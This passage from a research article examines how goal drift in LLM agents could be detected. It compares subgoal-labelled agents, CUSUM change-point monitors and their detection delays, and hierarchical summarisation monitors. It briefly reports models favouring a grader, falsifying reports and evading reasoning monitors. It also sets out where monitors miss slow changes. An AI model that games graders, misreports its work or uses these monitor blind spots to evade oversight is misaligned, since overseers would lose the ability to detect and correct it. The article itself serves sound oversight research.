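Reversing the beliefs changed the late version's behaviour by 78 percentage points and the early version's by 16 points. The result was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a report. In 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

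The experiment compares outcomes between tasks instead of following an aim through a long run, so it does not measure timescales. It also does not establish that pleasing the grader is a top-level goal. Højmark and colleagues' definition includes models that want approval for its own sake and models that seek it as a subgoal to protect another aim, for example by avoiding changes to themselves.

### Agents that write down their subgoals

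A direct test of nested timescales requires knowing which subgoal an agent has at each step, and some recent agents write this down. In *HiMAC*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a list of subgoals in ordinary language and then carry them out in order. The model produces a special marker when it finishes a subgoal, and the system moves on to the next, so each subgoal works much like an option in reinforcement learning.

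In the paper's equations, each action depends only on the observations so far and the current subgoal. This can be tested, because the user's request should not help an observer who knows both to predict the action, unless the observations repeat the request. Subgoals vary in length, and when the researchers replaced the marker with a fixed number of steps per subgoal, success on simulated household tasks fell from 92% to 88%. However, two of the three test environments stop after 15 steps, which is too few to reveal a slow process within a run.

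Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, gave a web-browsing agent a checklist of subgoals. At every step, the model judges which ones it has completed, so an observer can follow its progress. In a separate check of the subgoals' quality, a randomly chosen successful run would have completed a larger share of its subgoals than a randomly chosen failed run about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. But about 40% of the successful runs did not complete every subgoal, because agents sometimes completed the task another way. Treating the checklist as a record of what the agent was pursuing would mislabel parts of those runs.

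Other designs divide the work between a planner, which sets subgoals, and an actor, which chooses actions. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such pairs in puzzle games and grid worlds, where the actor's consecutive turns under one subgoal form a labelled segment. In 31% of failed runs, the actor did not follow its assigned subgoal. In 85% of them, the planner and actor disagreed at least once about the state of the game, such as which square a box was on. An actor that is wrong about the board could pursue its assigned subgoal with moves that seem to serve another. Wrong labels would weaken the conditioning test, as they did for the coding agent.

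In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) published longer labelled trajectories of an agent that handles everyday requests from work, study and home life. The full version averaged about 52 tool calls per task, divided into up to six subtasks. Later subtasks receive short answers and files from earlier ones, but not the full record of how the agent produced them. The system also keeps the original request when it compresses the context. This design leaves fewer ways for an early action to affect a much later one, so researchers could examine each separately.

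### Measuring goal information against lag

None of these studies reports a decay curve for goal information in a language-model agent. Salle and colleagues came closest by counting the rules missing from summaries as the number of compactions increased, but they did not measure how the goal's effect on actions changed with the number of steps. Arike and colleagues plotted drift over time, as did Menon and colleagues, but both sets of scores include the results of earlier investments as well as the agent's current choice.

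Such a curve would be easier to measure in agents with written subgoals. Researchers could randomly assign one of two requests that call for the same subgoals in different proportions, as repair and speed did for the coding agent. At each step, they would measure how much the action reveals about the request to an observer who already knows the state. In half the runs, they could also delete the request and any plan based on it from the context at a random step. An immediate drop in this information would mean the agent had been relying on the deleted text. A gradual decline would suggest its earlier actions, or the files it had changed, still supplied some of the information.

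To test whether a subgoal outlasts its purpose, the researchers would compare runs with the same request and current subgoal but different previous subgoals. At each step after the previous subgoal ended, they would measure how many bits of information the actions still gave about it. The two-level model predicts zero bits from the first step. The researchers would also need to put the environment in the same state in every run when the previous subgoal ended. In the trading simulation, they could give every agent an identical portfolio at the threshold, so that the effects of stocks left over from the earlier phase would not be mistaken for a lasting subgoal.

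## What separate timescales would mean for monitoring AI agents

AI agents can now do jobs long enough for a goal to change partway through. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI testing organisation METR, defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert would take. The horizon varies with the kind of work, and it doesn't give the number of steps the agent takes, because an agent may need far less time than the expert. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take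 four to eight.

A monitor is a person or program that watches an agent's trajectory for signs of trouble. On a long job, checking each action separately may not be enough. As *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, goal drift is hard to catch as it happens because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. A monitor based on timescales would instead check whether the agent's choices over a long stretch still fit the goal it was given. Researchers do not appear to have tested such a monitor on real agents, so predictions of how it would behave have to come from the two-level model.

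### Four patterns and their false alarms

In that model, the slow part of an agent's behaviour is how often it picks each option across many choices. The model predicts four patterns that a monitor might see.

| What is happening | What the record should show | Most likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | Subgoals come and go, but the long-run share of each option stays the same | One long subgoal looks like a new goal |
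| The goal has changed | The long-run shares move to new values | The environment has changed, or the user has asked for something else |
| An old subgoal still has influence | Actions depend on the previous subgoal even when the current subgoal and the goal are the same | Files or other products of the old subgoal still affect the work |
| The agent has a goal that nobody assigned | Long-range dependence remains after the observer accounts for the assigned goal and the environment | The agent is stuck repeating itself |

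Normal work can set off an alarm if the monitor treats every step as new evidence. Suppose the monitor keeps a tally that rises by one for each step of profiling, falls by one for each step of debugging and never drops below zero, and it raises an alarm when the tally reaches seven. When the coding agent's goal is repair, it picks debugging 80% of the time, but its stretches of profiling still last 12.5 steps on average, and at least 61% of them would set off the alarm. Counting choices of options instead of steps avoids this, because the agent makes each choice independently of the last. Designing a monitor for the slow timescale therefore still requires knowing the fast one, which determines how far apart two observations must be to count as separate evidence.

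The monitor also needs a baseline from other runs, because a single run's decay curve can't show whether a constant goal is the right one. The baseline should come from the same stage of similar jobs, because an agent would normally test more and search less near the end of a job.

A changed goal should move the shares away from that baseline. But the shares move in the same way if a queue of user reports turns from crashes to slowness, so the monitor has to record what the agent received as well as what it did. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines the onset of drift as the step after which a run that had matched an acceptable way of doing the task no longer matches any. It adds that the agent can still return to sensible actions for a while after that step. For example, an agent pursuing an attacker's subgoal may happen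 to make a request that the real task also needs. The shares may then move only part of the way to their new values.

An old subgoal's influence is harder to interpret, because carrying something over from earlier work is often useful. In the ten-day run that Nijkamp and colleagues describe, one worker (a subordinate session of the agent) stopped before the job it was watching had finished, which left a machine idle. The agent then added a rule against this to the instructions for every later worker. When it happened again, the rule became part of the software around the agent, and the problem did not recur. That early subtask rightly affected behaviour for the rest of the run.

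*DriftGuard* (2026) studies influence through an agent's stored memories more directly, by comparing pairs of counterfactual trajectories to isolate a memory's effect on the agent's actions. It checks whether the next action uses a different tool, different details (such as another destination) or a different order of calls. It then separately measures whether the rest of the run becomes less secure or less successful, because a changed plan may not matter. Mutual information alone can't distinguish a change in actions from a worse outcome. The worker's rule would probably count as a real effect on actions with a good outcome.

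Retry loops could easily look like a goal that nobody assigned. *AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 238 failed and 202 successful runs by web-browsing agents, pairing runs of the same task. Recovery, such as repeating searches and retrying pages, made up 44.6% of the steps in failed runs and 12.0% in successful ones. If each step is counted as either recovery or other work, this difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.13 between distant steps of the same run, in a pool with equal numbers of failed and successful runs, all of the same length. The assigned task would not explain the correlation, but no hidden goal would be involved. Loops are fairly easy to find, since a simple rule that flagged repeated actions and errors matched experts' judgements about as well as the paper's more elaborate method.

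Even if a monitor ruled out loops, habits and the environment as explanations for a slow process, the purpose of that process would still be unknown. An agent's goal may also never show in its actions, and then none of these patterns would reveal it.

### How long a changed goal takes to detect

Detecting that a goal has changed takes much less data than measuring a decay time. Estimating the decay time of the coding agent's goal to within 10% took about 100 goal changes, but a monitor has to detect only one if the expected behavior is already known. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring language models as online change-point detection, which means detecting a change in a stream of data quickly without raising too many false alarms.

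The standard method is the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM. In the form that *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives, the monitor updates a score after each observation,

Λ_n = max(0, Λ_(n−1) + ln [p₁(x_n) / p₀(x_n)]),

where p₀ is the probability of the observation before the change and p₁ is its probability afterwards. It raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Stopping the score at zero prevents a long period of normal work from building up credit that later evidence would have to overcome.

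Suppose the coding agent's goal changes from repair to speed, so the share of debugging among its choices falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The monitor knows both shares and sees every choice. Profiling is four times as likely after the change as before it, so each choice of profiling adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the score, and each choice of debugging subtracts the same amount. After the change, the average gain per choice is

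D = 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.83 nats.

A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily an observer can distinguish one distribution from another.

If γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, the delay before a correct alarm is roughly

delay ≈ ln γ / D.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains this by dividing the evidence needed by the evidence each observation supplies. Allowing one false alarm per γ observations requires ln γ nats of evidence before stopping, and each observation supplies D nats on average. With one false alarm per 10,000 choices, ln γ is 9.21 and the delay is 11 choices, or 110 steps at 10 steps per option. If the share of debugging instead falls from 0.55 to 0.45, each choice supplies only 0.020 nats, and the delay is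 about 460 choices, or 4,600 steps.

This approximation becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare, and it can overestimate the delay for small changes. Here, every choice moves the score up or down by the same amount, so the rule is equivalent to the earlier tally, counted in choices, and the exact delay is easy to calculate. The exact figures below use the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms to at most one per 10,000 choices, and assume the score starts at zero, the worst case.

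| Share of debugging before and after | Evidence per choice in nats | Approximate delay in choices | Exact delay in choices | Exact delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.83 | 11 | 11 | 110 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.081 | 114 | 75 | 750 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.020 | 460 | 225 | 2,250 |

For the smallest change, the approximation gives about twice the true delay. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) cites a proof that a threshold of ln γ is enough to meet the limit on false alarms, but a lower one may also be enough. Here, a threshold of ln γ requires the tally to reach 46, and false alarms would occur only once per 560,000 choices. Raising the alarm at a tally of 27 would still limit them to one per 12,000 choices. Even with the lower threshold, a change one-sixth as large takes about 20 times as long to detect.

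These delays are long compared with many runs. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes sessions with coding agents as lasting hundreds to thousands of turns. The 42 long development sessions that Zheng and colleagues annotated contained 5,620 calls to a language model, an average of about 134 per session. If each call is one step and the goal changes at a random point in a session of that length, there is only an 18% chance that at least 110 steps remain. The monitor would therefore usually miss even the large change unless its score carried over to the next session.

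Making false alarms rarer delays detection slightly for large changes and much more for small ones. If a company ran 1,000 copies of the coding agent for 1,000 steps each per day, the copies would make 100,000 choices a day and trigger about ten false alarms at the rate assumed here. Reducing that to one false alarm a day would add about 28 steps to the delay for the large change and about 1,150 steps for the smallest.

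A real monitor would often take longer. The calculation assumes that it sees every choice, but when the coding agent picks the same option twice in a row, the record shows one unbroken stretch. A monitor that sees only which option is running gets 0.038 nats per step instead of 0.083, which roughly doubles the delay for the large change. The delay grows even more if the agent sometimes returns to its old goal. If it served that goal on a random half of its choices, it would pick debugging and profiling equally often, and an alarm set at seven would take 56 choices on average instead of 11.

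A monitor also wouldn't normally know the new shares in advance. It could test for many possible changes at once, but would then need stricter thresholds to avoid extra false alarms. In the example, the choices are independent once the goal is fixed, whereas an agent's next subgoal usually depends on how the last one went. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* suggests looking for a change in how each observation depends on the past, instead of a change in overall frequencies. For a coding agent, this could mean comparing what it does after a failed test with what it normally does after one.

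How much harm a delay does depends on what the agent does in the meantime. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* calls an operation irreversible if the agent can't restore what was there before using only the information it has when it tries to recover. If an agent only reads and edits files under version control, a person can undo 110 steps of work on the wrong goal. But an agent that can delete a database can do so in one step, so a monitor that waits for a pattern to build up can't replace checks on individual dangerous actions.

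### Systems that read trajectories at several levels

Developers already have tools that describe long runs at more than one level, although not by measuring timescales. One of them, AgentPProf, is modeled on profilers, which show programmers where a program spends its time. A language model reads the trajectory, marks each step where the agent starts a different piece of work, and gives each stretch a short name beginning with a verb. It then divides each stretch the same way until no piece needs splitting. In one run, it named a stretch "build deployment system" and part of that stretch "diagnose authentication".

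The researchers compared these divisions with 2,948 stages that people had marked in 405 coding runs. They used B³ F1, which measures, for each operation, how well its group matches the group a person put it in. AgentPProf scored 0.764, compared with 0.663 for the best statistical method and 0.541 for grouping operations by type of action. Finding exact boundaries was harder. AgentPProf's F1 score was 0.480, and the statistical method's was 0.266.

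Most of the errors came from dividing the work too finely. The tool made 4,496 marks in 17,148 steps, or one every 3.8 steps, while the human stages averaged about 5.8 steps. Using the marks to measure how long subgoals last would therefore give an answer about a third too short.

The program requires every smaller stretch to fit inside a larger one and a single stretch to cover the whole session, so its output is always nested. Even an agent that wandered between unrelated jobs would receive a hierarchy, so the nesting is not evidence that the agent had a hierarchy of goals. The output is more useful for finding a subgoal that has gone on too long. In three failed attempts at the same deployment task, diagnosing authentication took 21% of the operations but 46% of the tokens. The agents kept trying variations of the same connection method instead of fixing the underlying password problem.

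AgentPProf could also supply the data for a sequential test. It can process logs while the agent is still running, and it reduced 3,895 different names for stretches of work to 783 standard ones. A monitor could count how often an agent takes up each named subgoal and compare the counts with those from other runs of the same task, as with debugging and profiling. The boundary errors would matter less for these counts than for measuring durations, if the tool made them equally often in both sets of runs.

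Anthropic built a two-level system to detect misuse of agents that use a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of clicking a button on a website, which could be a test of the site or part of a scheme to defraud advertisers. A single click doesn't show which it is, but thousands of them may. A language model first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, describing the user's intent and what happened. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and reports the overall pattern. People review the reports it flags and can follow its references back to the original interactions.

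Members of Anthropic's safeguards team judged 96% of the first-level summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. The second-level summaries are harder to score because their conclusions are broader, but in practice reviewers found them a highly reliable guide to how people were using the system. The second-level summaries also flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, although the instructions for producing them had not specifically covered such attempts.

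The system looks for harmful aims in users rather than changes in a model's own goal, but the problem is much the same, since an aim that is invisible in one action can be clear across many. Both the system and AgentPProf interpret the meaning of text, which gives them a large advantage because they can describe what the agent or user seems to be trying to do. But they can miss a slow shift that no single summary mentions, much as compaction summaries omit rules that never seemed important to the current step. Neither measures how dependence between actions fades, and their levels correspond to different amounts of activity rather than separate decay times.

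### Compared with reading plans or activations

A written plan can reveal a changed goal immediately. If the coding agent writes that it will now concentrate on speed, a monitor that reads the plan doesn't have to wait 110 steps. Reading can also detect changes that don't affect the frequencies. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts doing so for different reasons. A test of its approval rate would miss the change, but its written reasoning might show it.

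The text may not match what the agent is doing. For example, the actors that Li and colleagues studied sometimes ignored their assigned subgoals. *Recursive Governance* treats a large, lasting shift in an agent's stated reasoning as grounds for review, but not as proof of what is driving the agent. In OpenAI's tests, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company's newer model was sometimes better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

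Automated comparisons of text also depend on someone anticipating the problem. *Nautilus Compass* scores a coding session by how closely its text resembles good and bad reference examples. Its AUC is the probability that a case of drift scores higher than a normal case. Changes to the method raised this from 0.51, about chance, to 0.92, and the choice of reference examples mattered most. Text from an agent pursuing a goal the developers did not anticipate might resemble neither set.

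Probing a model's activations could reveal its goals without waiting for it to act or relying on what it writes. But this requires access to the model's internals, and researchers have to train the probe on examples with known goals. The available results are better for subgoals than for top-level goals. Kobayashi and colleagues, for example, decoded only the current subgoal. A probe that distinguishes repair from speed also could not be expected to recognise a third goal.

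If an agent's goal changes in a way that affects its behaviour, its actions will eventually change too, so a monitor can look for the change in statistics of those actions. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals or depend on the agent's honesty. However, standard action labels may be too crude to show the change. In the deployment task, 102 of the 105 authentication operations were labelled "run", as were 97 unrelated operations. A monitor would probably need a language model to produce better labels, and misleading explanations from the agent in the log could cause that model to mislabel actions. Giving it only the commands and their results would reduce this risk.

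The statistical test would therefore be most useful alongside a monitor that reads the agent's plan. Suppose the coding agent's plan still gives repair as its goal, but the agent has mostly picked profiling in its last eleven choices. Reading the plan alone would reveal no change, and the test alone could not distinguish a new goal from a batch of complaints about slowness. Together they would show that the plan and the behaviour no longer match, and a person could check the incoming reports to see whether the agent's goal had changed or only the work it was being given.
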